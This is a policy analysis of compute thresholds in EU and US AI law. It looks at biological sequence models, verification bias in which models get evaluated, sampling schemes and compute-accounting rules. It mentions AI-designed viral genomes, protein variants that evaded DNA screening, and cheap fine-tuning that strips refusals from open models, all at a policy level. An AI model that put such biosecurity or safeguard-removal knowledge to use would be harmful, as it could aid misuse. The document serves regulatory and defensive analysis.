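Genome models learn from DNA. Evo 2, developed by the Arc Institute, Nvidia and several universities, predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next token. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the largest version trained on 9.3 trillion letters from organisms ranging from bacteria to humans. The model was trained without labels showing which mutations cause disease, but it gives low probabilities to mutations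 that disrupt important genes, so researchers can use it to estimate whether an unfamiliar mutation is harmful.

Language models that discuss biology learn mainly from text. They can explain a paper or help plan an experiment, but they usually rely on other software to predict a protein's shape. Hopkins (2025) writes in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* that chatbots might help more people succeed at a biological attack, while biological models could make an attack far more devastating.

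Some newer models belong to both groups. In October 2026, Hugging Face released Carbon-X, which has 14 billion parameters and builds on Alibaba's language model Qwen3-14B. AiSeek's *Hugging Face releases 14 billion-parameter Carbon-X* (2026) reports that users can ask the model questions about a DNA sequence in plain language, or ask it to write one. Nobody has yet tested the model's output in a laboratory.

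### How much compute they take

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Above 10²³? | Share of the EU's 10²⁵ | Share of the states' 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | about 3 × 10²¹ | no | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| Evo 1 (2024) | 1.26 × 10²² | no | 0.13% | 0.013% |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | 6 × 10²³ | yes | 6% | 0.6% |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | yes | 11% | 1.1% |
| Evo 2, largest version (2025) | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | yes | 23% | 2.3% |
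| Carbon-X, base model only (2026) | about 3 × 10²⁴ | yes | 30% | 3% |

Brixi and colleagues list the figures for the Evo models, ESM3 and xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. The AlphaFold 2 figure is a rough estimate from the hardware-based formula. DeepMind trained the model for about 11 days on 128 TPU v3 cores, and the estimate assumes 40% utilisation. The Carbon-X figure comes from applying the design-based formula to the roughly 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen3. Nearly all of that compute went into learning from text and code, so Evo 2 is a better guide to the scale of purely biological training.

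It is harder to tell where the largest purely biological models of 2026 fall relative to the thresholds. Biohub (2026), the research organisation that acquired EvolutionaryScale, released a protein model called ESMC in May, trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. At around 300 amino acids per sequence, that is about 840 billion tokens. A model the size of the largest ESM3, with 98 billion parameters, would have to train on them about 20 times to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

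The training compute of biological models is still growing, but more slowly than it once did. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that it had risen 8- to 10-fold a year over six years. A later Epoch AI analysis, based on the models with the most compute, found that training compute for the largest protein and DNA language models has grown 3.7-fold a year since 2021, with a plausible range of 2 to 6. For specialised models such as AlphaFold, it has grown 2.2-fold a year since 2022, and the largest of these use about a tenth as much compute as the largest language models for proteins and DNA.

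If training compute keeps growing 3.7-fold a year from Evo 2's release in February 2025, a biological model would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in spring 2026 and 10²⁶ in early 2028. The largest models may therefore cross the thresholds, but specialised ones will take much longer.

### Whether more compute makes a better tool

EvolutionaryScale built ESM3 believing that biological models improve with scale as language models do. Its *ESM3* paper states that larger models gain abilities that smaller ones lack, and that generalist models are overtaking specialists in many fields. Other results partly support this. xTrimoPGLM outperforms Meta's smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmark tasks, and both sizes of Evo 2 complete genes more accurately than Evo 1.

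A general biological model trained with a lot of compute can still perform worse than a small specialised one. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that purpose-built tools continue to outperform large foundation models on specific tasks. In a November 2025 benchmarking study, general DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting how active a gene would be, though fine-tuning might close the gap. Large biological models also have difficulty predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. A regulator who ranked tools by compute could therefore put the most useful tool for a particular purpose near the bottom.

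Training data can matter more than the amount of compute. Before training Evo 2, its developers removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. When they tried to make the model produce proteins from human viruses, its output was no better than chance. Its predictions about mutations in those viruses also did not correlate with laboratory measurements. Including the viral genomes might have made Evo 2 much more dangerous while hardly changing its training compute.

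Using more compute at inference can also improve these tools' output. Brixi and colleagues had Evo 2 write DNA in short segments, while two other models predicted whether each candidate had a desired property. Generating 30 or more candidates at each step and continuing from the best two gave much better designs than accepting the first. A user who combines several small tools in this way gains abilities that cannot be inferred from any one tool's training compute.

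### Outside the legal categories

The EU's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models. ESM3 fails the language test in the European Commission's rule of thumb for that category because it generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the EU's AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They note that the Commission justifies the language test in its guidelines by arguing that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives such a wide range of abilities. The Commission also lists models of physical systems there as examples of models that are not general-purpose.

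Hopkins thinks the Commission could include the largest biological models without changing the law. It could declare that protein and DNA sequences count as "language", since the guidelines do not say that the language must be human. Or it could use an exception in the guidelines for models that fail the rule of thumb but can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The exception seems more natural, because the Commission's reasons for the language test fit human language much better than protein sequences. It is debatable, though, whether designing, folding and annotating proteins are "distinct tasks" or just parts of one field.

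Neither reading would reach the version of ESM3 that anyone can download. Qureshi and colleagues give its training compute as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but that figure belongs to the largest version, which users can reach only through EvolutionaryScale's servers. The open version has 1.4 billion parameters. Even if it had trained on as many tokens as the largest one, about 1.8 trillion, its total would be

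6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (1.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.5 × 10²² FLOP,

well below the 10²³ in the Commission's rule of thumb. And a biological model that did count as general-purpose would still be below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Commission would have to designate it individually before its provider had to assess systemic risk.

Carbon-X fits the Commission's rule of thumb because its base model took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and it can answer questions in English. Evo 2 took a similar amount of compute but does not fit because it does not generate language, although it may be just as capable as Carbon-X with DNA.

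The American state laws cover only foundation models, which they define as models trained on broad data and designed for general output. Evo 2's developers call it a biological foundation model, but a court might not consider DNA alone to be broad data. A narrow structure predictor would almost certainly fall outside the definition. Whether Evo 2 meets the definition has little practical effect for now, because it would need 44 times as much training compute to reach the states' threshold.

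### The lower threshold in the Biden order

Executive Order 14110 avoided both problems for some biological models. From October 2023, it required reports on any model trained on "primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. This rule was to apply until the Secretary of Commerce wrote a lasting definition.

When Epoch AI reviewed nearly a hundred biological sequence models in early 2024, xTrimoPGLM's training compute was six times the order's biological threshold, and more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of it. The order applied to American companies, so it probably did not cover xTrimoPGLM's Chinese developers. The largest ESM3 model, which an American company announced later in 2024, was at ten times the threshold. Evo 2 was at 22 times the threshold, but it came out a month after President Trump revoked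 the order in January 2025. The state laws that kept the order's 10²⁶ threshold did not adopt the biological one.

Even while the order was in force, the word "primarily" excluded some models trained on biological data. Meta's Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter language model, was trained with more than 10²³ operations, partly on protein and gene databases, but most of its training data was text. Epoch AI pointed out that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations typically uses about 10 trillion tokens of data, which could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences. At 300 amino acids each, the sequences would make up only about a fifth of the data, so the model would not be trained primarily on biological data. It might still match or outperform a smaller model that the order covered.

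### Evidence about the danger

The broadest survey of these tools is the Global Risk Index by the American think tank RAND and the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, described in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). The researchers divided the field into eight categories, including protein engineering, genome design, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They found 1,131 tools, 890 of them in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches. From these they shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier and chose 57 for full assessment. They scored each one on its abilities relevant to misuse, its maturity and its availability.

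RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 finalist tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed individual follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools were open source. The finalists came from developers in 24 countries, and most of the tools were less than 18 months old at the time of the study.

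The researchers chose the finalists for their advanced abilities and to cover a variety of tasks, so the 23% rated Red is not an estimate for all 1,131 tools. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, points out that the index does not name the finalists, so outsiders cannot work out how many of the Red tools a 10²³ threshold would have caught. However, Zakaria says that many biological design tools need only modest compute. RAND is building an observatory to update the assessments as new tools appear.

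Laboratory results show that some AI designs work in living things. Zakaria describes an experiment in which researchers used generative models to design complete genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised the genomes, and some produced working viruses that killed *E. coli*. The experiment shows that AI can design a whole viral genome, but not that it can design a human pathogen, because bacteriophages don't infect people. Evo 2 can write much longer sequences that resemble a small bacterial genome or a yeast chromosome, but Brixi and colleagues checked these only by computer, not in living cells.

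Researchers disagree about how much the tools would help an attacker. According to Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin and colleagues in 2025 considered biological tools highly capable but unlikely to add much to real-world risk, and found few robust models of that risk to test the claim against. Qureshi and colleagues respond with a model that treats an attack as a chain of seven steps, all of which must succeed. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier.

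An invented example shows why several small improvements could matter. If an attack requires seven independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds 0.8% of the time. Raising four of those chances to 75% makes success five times as likely, at 4%. But if the attacker has no chance at one of the remaining steps, for instance because they lack laboratory skills, the total stays at zero. Qureshi and colleagues accept that their ratings are subjective and that their model combines obstacles such as getting materials and avoiding detection into a single step.

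Experiments with people have so far mainly tested whether chatbots help novices in the laboratory, and Teran describes the early results as mixed. They provide little evidence about what an expert could do with a design tool. A novice whose chatbot can operate the tool may be more worrying. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry group, focuses on this combination, and Zakaria warns that it could lower the barriers to misuse. According to Teran, agents that write code have already made biological software easier to run, though some experts saw signs that Anthropic and OpenAI had become more cautious about connecting their models to it. Safety tests of a flagged chatbot could cover this danger only if the testers also gave it the unflagged tools.

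### Remedies that still depend on training

Restoring the 10²³ threshold would be the simplest change. It would flag the largest ESM3 and Evo 2, but not AlphaFold 2, Evo 1 or the open version of ESM3. A threshold of 10²² would add Evo 1 and other models from universities and companies, but would probably still miss the open ESM3 if it was trained on less data than the largest version.

A threshold for biological models would burden much smaller organisations than a general threshold does. At the 2024 price of about $7 million per 10²⁵ operations, the chips for a 10²³ run cost about $70,000, and those for a 10²² run about $7,000. A university group could easily spend more on a risk assessment than on training the model, and most of the models it assessed would probably be harmless. Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties and that the EU exempts models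 developed solely for scientific research. That exemption protects academics, but it could also cover a dangerous model trained at a university. Requiring a short notification at 10²³ would be easier to justify than imposing the full set of duties.

Lawmakers could instead base the trigger on a model's training data. A rule might cover any model trained on detailed data about dangerous human viruses, regardless of its size or how much text was also in its training data. This would cover small tools and hybrids that are not primarily biological. It would also exempt many harmless models and give developers a reason to leave such data out, as Evo 2's developers did. A RAND strategy published in August 2026 likewise recommends protecting certain biological datasets as well as the tools themselves, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

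A data rule also has weaknesses. Much of the data is already public, and vaccine researchers need it. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task might undo the protection Evo 2 gets from leaving data out of its training. The rule would therefore have to cover people who modify a model, and they may be harder to find than its developer.

### Assessing function and controlling access

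Assessment by function is based on what a tool can do, regardless of its compute or data. In February 2026, RAND published a scoring tool that, according to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), focuses on five functions of viruses, including which hosts they infect and how they spread. It rates how severe a change would be and how much skill someone would need to make it with AI's help. This approach comes closest to measuring the danger, and it could flag a tool trained on a single chip. But someone has to find and assess each tool, and the Global Risk Index fully assessed only 57 of 1,131 tools. Experts whom Teran interviewed also complained that the field had produced many evaluations without deciding which results would be unacceptable.

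Once an assessment identifies a risky tool, managed access can limit who uses it. NTI proposes a framework in which developers sort tools by risk, offer different levels of access and check that users are legitimate. EvolutionaryScale kept its two larger ESM3 models on its own servers, with safety filters. OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind, a language model for biology that it released in April 2026, to approved organisations. Such controls let most scientists continue their work, but they cause some delay and rely on a company's judgment about who is legitimate.

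Managed access has to begin before release, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Epoch AI found that the developers of most biological sequence models let anyone download the parameters. But outsiders know less about what closed tools can do. The safeguards companies use for chatbots may not help much either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, finds that alignment methods for general models transfer poorly to biological ones.

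Screening DNA orders works at a later stage and does not require anyone to identify the model. A company that makes DNA to order compares each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. The Belfer Center at Harvard notes that existing US frameworks improve screening for federally funded work but do not bind all private DNA suppliers. On 4 February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill, S.3741, that would make screening and customer checks mandatory.

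Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers found that AI-generated variants of harmful proteins could pass suppliers' screening software, which led to updated detection methods. Teran notes that analysts have the same worry about S.3741, which relies on similarity to known sequences, because a new design may do the same thing as a listed sequence without resembling it. Some proposals would instead have suppliers predict what a sequence does, which would require capable biological models.

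## Verification bias and the models nobody checks

If evaluators mostly test the models that a compute threshold flags, they will find few of the dangerous models it misses, and the threshold will look more sensitive than it is. Medical researchers call this error verification bias.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, the definitive test, only for men whose PSA is above a set level. Most cancers in other men go undiscovered, so nearly all the known cancers are in men with high PSA.

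The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial avoided this problem. It enrolled nearly 19,000 men with a PSA of 3 nanograms per millilitre or less, gave them a drug or a placebo for seven years, and then offered them all a biopsy. *Getting It Right* reports that more than half of the men in the placebo group found to have cancer had passed every PSA test and physical examination during the trial. Many medical studies lack such a check. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major journals, 54% of which had verification bias.

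### Begg and Greenes's correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It uses the patients who did have the definitive examination to estimate how many of the others are ill. Applied to AI models, the formula is

S = (F × a) / (F × a + U × b)

where S is the sensitivity, F the number of flagged models, U the number of unflagged ones, a the share of evaluated flagged models that turn out to be dangerous, and b the same share for evaluated unflagged models.

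In a made-up example, suppose a threshold flags 50 of 1,000 models. Evaluators test all 50 and find 30 dangerous. They also test 19 of the 950 unflagged models and find one dangerous. The threshold flagged 30 of the 31 known dangerous models, so its apparent sensitivity is 97%.

But one in 19 of the unflagged models they tested was dangerous. At that rate, there are 50 dangerous models among the 950, and

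S = 30 / (30 + 50) = 37.5%.

The threshold seemed to miss one in 31 dangerous models, but it probably misses most of them. The evaluators tested every flagged model, so the 60% share that are dangerous needs no correction.

### How much depends on one model

The corrected figure relies heavily on the single dangerous model that the evaluators found below the threshold.

| Dangerous models among the 19 | Estimated number among all 950 | Apparent sensitivity | Corrected sensitivity |
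|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50 | 97% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 94% | 23% |
| 3 | 150 | 91% | 17% |

Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give a formula for the standard error, a measure of this uncertainty. In the notation used here, it is

SE = S(1 − S) × √( N/(F × U) + (1 − a)/x + (1 − b)/y )

where N is the total number of models, and x and y are the numbers of dangerous models found among the flagged and unflagged ones. The three terms under the root are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.95, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged models. The 95% confidence interval runs from −8% to 83%. A negative sensitivity is impossible, which means that the approximation has broken down. An exact calculation for one case in 19 gives a range of 11% to 96%.

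Finding no dangerous models among the 19 would not be very reassuring either. If 139 of the 950 were dangerous, the true sensitivity would be only 18%, but a random sample of 19 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. Cronin and Vickers found a published case of this kind, a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The researchers had found no cancers among women who tested negative, and finding just one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

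If evaluators test no unflagged models, b is unknown and they can't use the formula. The sensitivity could be anywhere from 3%, if all 950 unflagged models are dangerous, to 100%, if none are. A regulator could take a total number of dangerous models from some outside source, but the result would depend on that assumption. The sensitivity would be 75% if the assumed total were 40 and 37.5% if it were 80.

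### When evaluators choose what to test

Begg and Greenes assumed that the decision to examine a patient depends only on the test result and other recorded facts, such as age. If doctors also act on hunches they don't record, the examined patients no longer represent the unexamined ones.

Suppose the evaluators chose their 19 models partly on suspicion, so that a dangerous unflagged model was five times as likely to be tested as a safe one. The 950 unflagged models would then include only about 10 dangerous ones, and the sensitivity would be 74%. If developers of dangerous models instead tended to avoid testing, so that these models were half as likely to be tested as safe ones, the same test results would imply 95 dangerous models among the 950 and a sensitivity of 24%.

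Arifin and Yusof show verification bias in real data on a heart scan. Of 1,423 patients with a positive scan, 427 had the definitive examination, but only 44 of the 1,265 with a negative scan did. The uncorrected estimate of sensitivity was 97.5%. Begg and Greenes's method lowered the estimate to 82%, and a method that allows the choice of patients for the examination to depend on the disease itself lowered it to 71%.

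### Which models evaluators tested in 2025 and 2026

EU law creates the same pattern in AI evaluation, since it requires evaluation only for flagged models. In practice, evaluators have also tested unflagged models, but mostly ones that seemed likely to be among the best.

The UK's AISI evaluated over 30 state-of-the-art models in its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and shared most of the results only with government and AI companies. The models were mainly general-purpose language models, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes. In 2026, AISI published a comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It chose the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open model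 in cybersecurity when it came out.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published evaluations of leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and then Kimi K2 Thinking. In 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the two institutes' joint testing of another Chinese model.

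OpenAI reported adversarial fine-tuning tests on its open gpt-oss models before release, retraining them as an attacker might to see how dangerous they could become. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, know of no other frontier open model whose developer reported such tests before release. OpenAI also let outsiders criticise drafts of its risk assessment, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

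Training compute is known for only some of these models.

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Below the EU's 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | yes |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ for the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, on which it builds | probably |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | about 3 × 10²⁴ for the pretraining of Kimi K2, on which it builds | probably |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 | not given in the assessments | unknown |

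At least three of the six are therefore probably below the EU's threshold. More of the tested models may be below the American states' threshold of 10²⁶, because both institutes use Claude models for comparison and Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 are below it. No one can give a full count, because AISI keeps many results private and developers rarely disclose training compute.

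The missing compute figures matter because an evaluation can't show whether a threshold missed a model unless the model's training compute is known. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI estimate that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. This result is evidence of a miss under the EU's rule only if K3 was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, because the rule flags models trained with more.

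American testing may also be getting harder to follow. Hsiao (2026) wrote in June, in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models. CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still appeared in July. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

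### Small, distilled and modified models

Small models get much less attention. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025. Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 both include small distilled models, and their reports did not mention tests of what the models could do after tampering. People have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

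Some researchers do test small models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared different sizes of Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 with and without safeguards and found that removing the safeguards made more difference in larger models. This gives compute thresholds some support, but the study covered only two families and estimated dangerous knowledge from harmless questions. Models within one family also tend to have similar training, so comparing them reveals little about a small model trained on the outputs of a much stronger model.

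Developers may use their own criteria to decide which models to test. Under one company's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a model counts as notably capable once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements have accumulated. Such a rule can catch gains that a compute count misses, but it can also create verification bias, because models that don't meet it may get less testing.

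Existing evaluations are a poor basis for Begg and Greenes's formula. Institutes choose the unflagged models most likely to be capable, so applying their results to all unflagged models would exaggerate the number of misses. But they rarely test modified models or biological tools, so they may also overlook whole groups of dangerous models, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

### Random and targeted checks below the threshold

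A regulator could avoid both errors by testing a random sample of unflagged models. In the invented example, where about 5% of unflagged models are dangerous, it would need to test 56 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous model. If it tested 190 and found ten dangerous, the corrected sensitivity would still be 37.5%, but the confidence interval would narrow to between 21% and 54%.

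Random checks spend most of the effort on harmless models. The regulator could instead sample more heavily from the four kinds of model that compute thresholds tend to miss, as long as it records each model's chance of selection. Suppose 150 of the 950 unflagged models are of these kinds. The regulator tests 60 of them and finds 12 dangerous, then tests 40 of the other 800 and finds one. Each model in the first group stands for 2.5 models and each in the second for 20, so the estimate is

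12 × 2.5 + 1 × 20 = 50 dangerous models,

the same as before. Without the weights, 13 dangerous models in 100 tests would suggest about 124 among the 950, and the sensitivity would appear to be 20% instead of 37.5%.

The tests would have to suit each kind of model. Evaluators could compare a distilled model with its teacher, and a model improved by reinforcement learning with its base model. Models that benefit from heavy inference would need a large token budget. Biological tools need different tests, because most cannot answer the questions used to test chatbots. These tools are also hard to find. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that their developers are numerous and spread across many countries.

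RAND plans to search the web automatically for new biological tools and have a language model sort them for expert review. This could find tools that no compute threshold would flag. But if experts review only the tools the language model selects, they won't learn which dangerous ones it missed. They would also need to review a random sample of the rest.

Incident reports could reveal misses without testing, but the EU and state laws require them mainly from developers that the threshold has already singled out. A regulator could accept reports about any model, much as the EU's scientific panel can alert the Commission to one. Some dangerous models could still go unreported, because nobody centrally monitors how people use open models and a dangerous model may not have caused an incident yet. Regulators therefore can't estimate the threshold's sensitivity from the number of reports, though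 a report can prove that the threshold missed a particular model.

### Using the same test on both sides

Even a perfect random sample would mislead if flagged models got a thorough evaluation and unflagged ones a quick check. If the quick check found only half the dangerous models, the estimate of 50 in the invented example should be 100, and the sensitivity would be 23%.

The institutes have shown that a common test is possible. AISI gave open and closed models the same 70 cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. But equal conditions can still favour some models. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to tune its setup for them. In its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from GLM-5.2's developer, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

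Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities. CAISI switched off the external filters around the American models for its capability tests, but did not test any model with its built-in refusals removed. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove these refusals. Fine-tuning a model to do so may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues, but trying every possible method would be far too expensive.

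Medicine's definitive examinations have the same weakness. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a study of cadavers in which a 12-needle biopsy found only 36–53% of all prostate cancers, but at least 80% of the clinically significant ones. An AI test that missed only weakly dangerous models would do little harm, but missing a strong model because the testers did not know how to use the model would be more serious.

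### Cost and access

Some of these tests are cheap to run. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated network attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the higher price, ten attempts by each of 190 models would cost about $87,000. Staff, hosting and tests in other fields would add much more, and new models appear constantly, but testing a sample of this size would still cost far less than evaluating every unflagged model.

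Open models are easier for evaluators to access. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Before Kimi K3's planned open release, the institutes could run only a few tests on it because of how it was hosted. K3's overall cybersecurity score is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Evaluators of closed models depend on the developer for access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get days instead of weeks, and that AISI and the evaluator Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that evaluators would miss fewer dangerous abilities if they had more time and deeper access. Both would take up the developer's staff time and increase the risk of leaks, though they think safeguards borrowed from other industries could manage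 that risk.

A small company with an unflagged closed model has less reason to cooperate than Anthropic does. If participation were voluntary, companies with something to hide could refuse, and the sample would no longer be random. The regulator would need the power to require access to any model it selected, and might have to pay for the tests so that small developers did not bear the cost.

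## Accounting rules for a whole development project

A regulator could count more of the compute behind each model instead of testing more models below the threshold. Developers rarely get a good model from a single training run. They try ideas on small models, abandon some versions, train other models to grade answers, and test the result for safety. An accounting rule determines how much of the compute used for this work counts toward the model's total.

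### From the final run to the whole project

The narrowest guidance comes from an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute excludes compute used on discarded versions and branches of a model, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. If a developer joins several models and trains the result further, the Forum treats it as one model and adds up all the compute. A chatbot and a separately trained safety filter count as two models with separate totals. Developers may ignore minor operations that change the total by less than 5%. The brief gives no rule for synthetic data, teacher models, reward models or safety training.

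The Forum also wants developers to report only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months. This saves work, but "best" usually means best overall. A developer with a strong general model and a weaker variant fine-tuned for hacking might report only the general one.

In their 2025 study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues presume the opposite, that compute counts unless there is a reason to exclude it. They count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

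The question about inputs matters for the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. During training, choosing each move by search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹, so counting only parameter updates would have missed 99.8% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count the search too, because the positions it produced were useful mainly to the network that was playing.

Their default, however, excludes synthetic data that other developers could reuse, failed experiments, discarded branches and the training of most auxiliary models. They do count models that train against each other, where each one's progress depends on the other's. The European Commission later adopted many of the same exclusions but counts private synthetic data.

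A broader rule would count the whole development project, including failed runs, discarded branches and auxiliary models. It could exempt safety work and freely available resources such as open datasets. The table applies the four approaches to an invented project.

| Activity | FLOP | Forum | Joint Research Centre study | Commission | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 × 10²⁴ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
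| Post-training | 10²⁴ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Private, reusable synthetic data | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | no rule | no | yes | yes |
| Failed runs and discarded branches | 4 × 10²⁴ | no | no | no | yes |
| Training reward models | 3 × 10²³ | no rule | no | no | yes |
| Safety evaluations | 2 × 10²³ | no rule | no | no | no |
| Total | | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 1.48 × 10²⁵ |

The Forum's total assumes that the developer leaves out anything the brief has no rule for. With that assumption, the same model is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP under two of the approaches and above it under the other two.

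### What a broad count gains

Developers can avoid reporting compute by shifting it to any activity that the rules exclude. For example, the Commission's rules leave out the training of an unreleased teacher model, which a whole-project count would include.

Experiments are also becoming more important to what models can do. If Kaplan is right that better algorithms have driven most recent progress, much of a new model's capability comes from research runs that the Commission does not count. A whole-project count would include the runs that led to a better method, even if the final training run was small.

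But developers could also exploit a project's boundaries. A company could call its teacher model a separate project, or finish its experiments before the new project officially begins. The rule would need to define when a project starts and which earlier work belongs to it.

Merged models raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer builds one large model out of ten existing ones, each trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer adds up the compute behind all ten, for a total of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest, here 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if the combined model uses the ten as specialised parts. They argue that such a combination mostly reuses its parts' existing abilities, but concede that developers could hide compute this way.

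### What a broad count loses

Compute is harder to measure when the count includes experiments as well as the final training run. A final run has a fixed design, a known amount of data and its own block of chips, while experiments are often small, numerous and run by different teams on shared machines. Erben and colleagues note that utilisation records can't separate two processes running on the same chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so they suggest that regulators accept average figures instead of a log from every chip.

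A rule that counts compute from the whole development project may also count one experiment toward many models. Suppose a company spends 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on research into better training methods and uses the results in five models. If each model's total includes all of that compute, even the smallest model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company instead divides the research compute equally among the models, each model's share is 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and releasing a sixth model lowers the totals of the other five.

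Counting a whole project's compute also makes the total a worse guide to what any one model can do. If two companies train identical models, but one first uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a run that fails because of a software error, that company's model gets a higher total but is no more capable. Later models may be just as capable with much lower totals, because a company that has found a better method can reuse it without repeating the research.

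These objections are strongest when a single number decides whether a model is flagged. They matter less if the regulator treats project compute as evidence about the company and keeps a separate total for each model.

### Safety work and free resources

Erben and colleagues advise against exempting techniques based on their purpose, even if that purpose is safety. They argue that safety training is often hard to tell from capability training, and that safety techniques can make a model more capable. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, may make it both better behaved and more useful. The appeal of an exemption is that a developer just below the threshold wouldn't have to choose between safer training and avoiding regulation.

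The Commission's rule is more workable. It excludes evaluations and red-teaming, which don't change the model, but counts any training that updates the model's parameters, whatever its purpose. Because safety training counts toward the total, a developer might still have a small reason to cut it, though it usually takes few operations. In the hypothetical project, if a tenth of post-training were for safety, exempting it would reduce the total by only about 1%.

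The accounting rules need a similar distinction for free public resources. Public data can be exempt because a developer can't work out how much compute went into every text on the web, and using data that everyone has gives no one an advantage over competitors. But if the exemption also covered the parameters of open models, which are free too, a developer could take an open model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, add 2 × 10²⁴ of its own, and report only the addition. The Commission's rule for existing parameters counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although its separate one-third cutoff for modifications would usually exempt an outside developer anyway.

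### Separate triggers for cost and compute

A law could flag a model if either its compute or its cost exceeds a threshold. The original New York law required both to exceed their thresholds, so it did not cover a model that was below either one.

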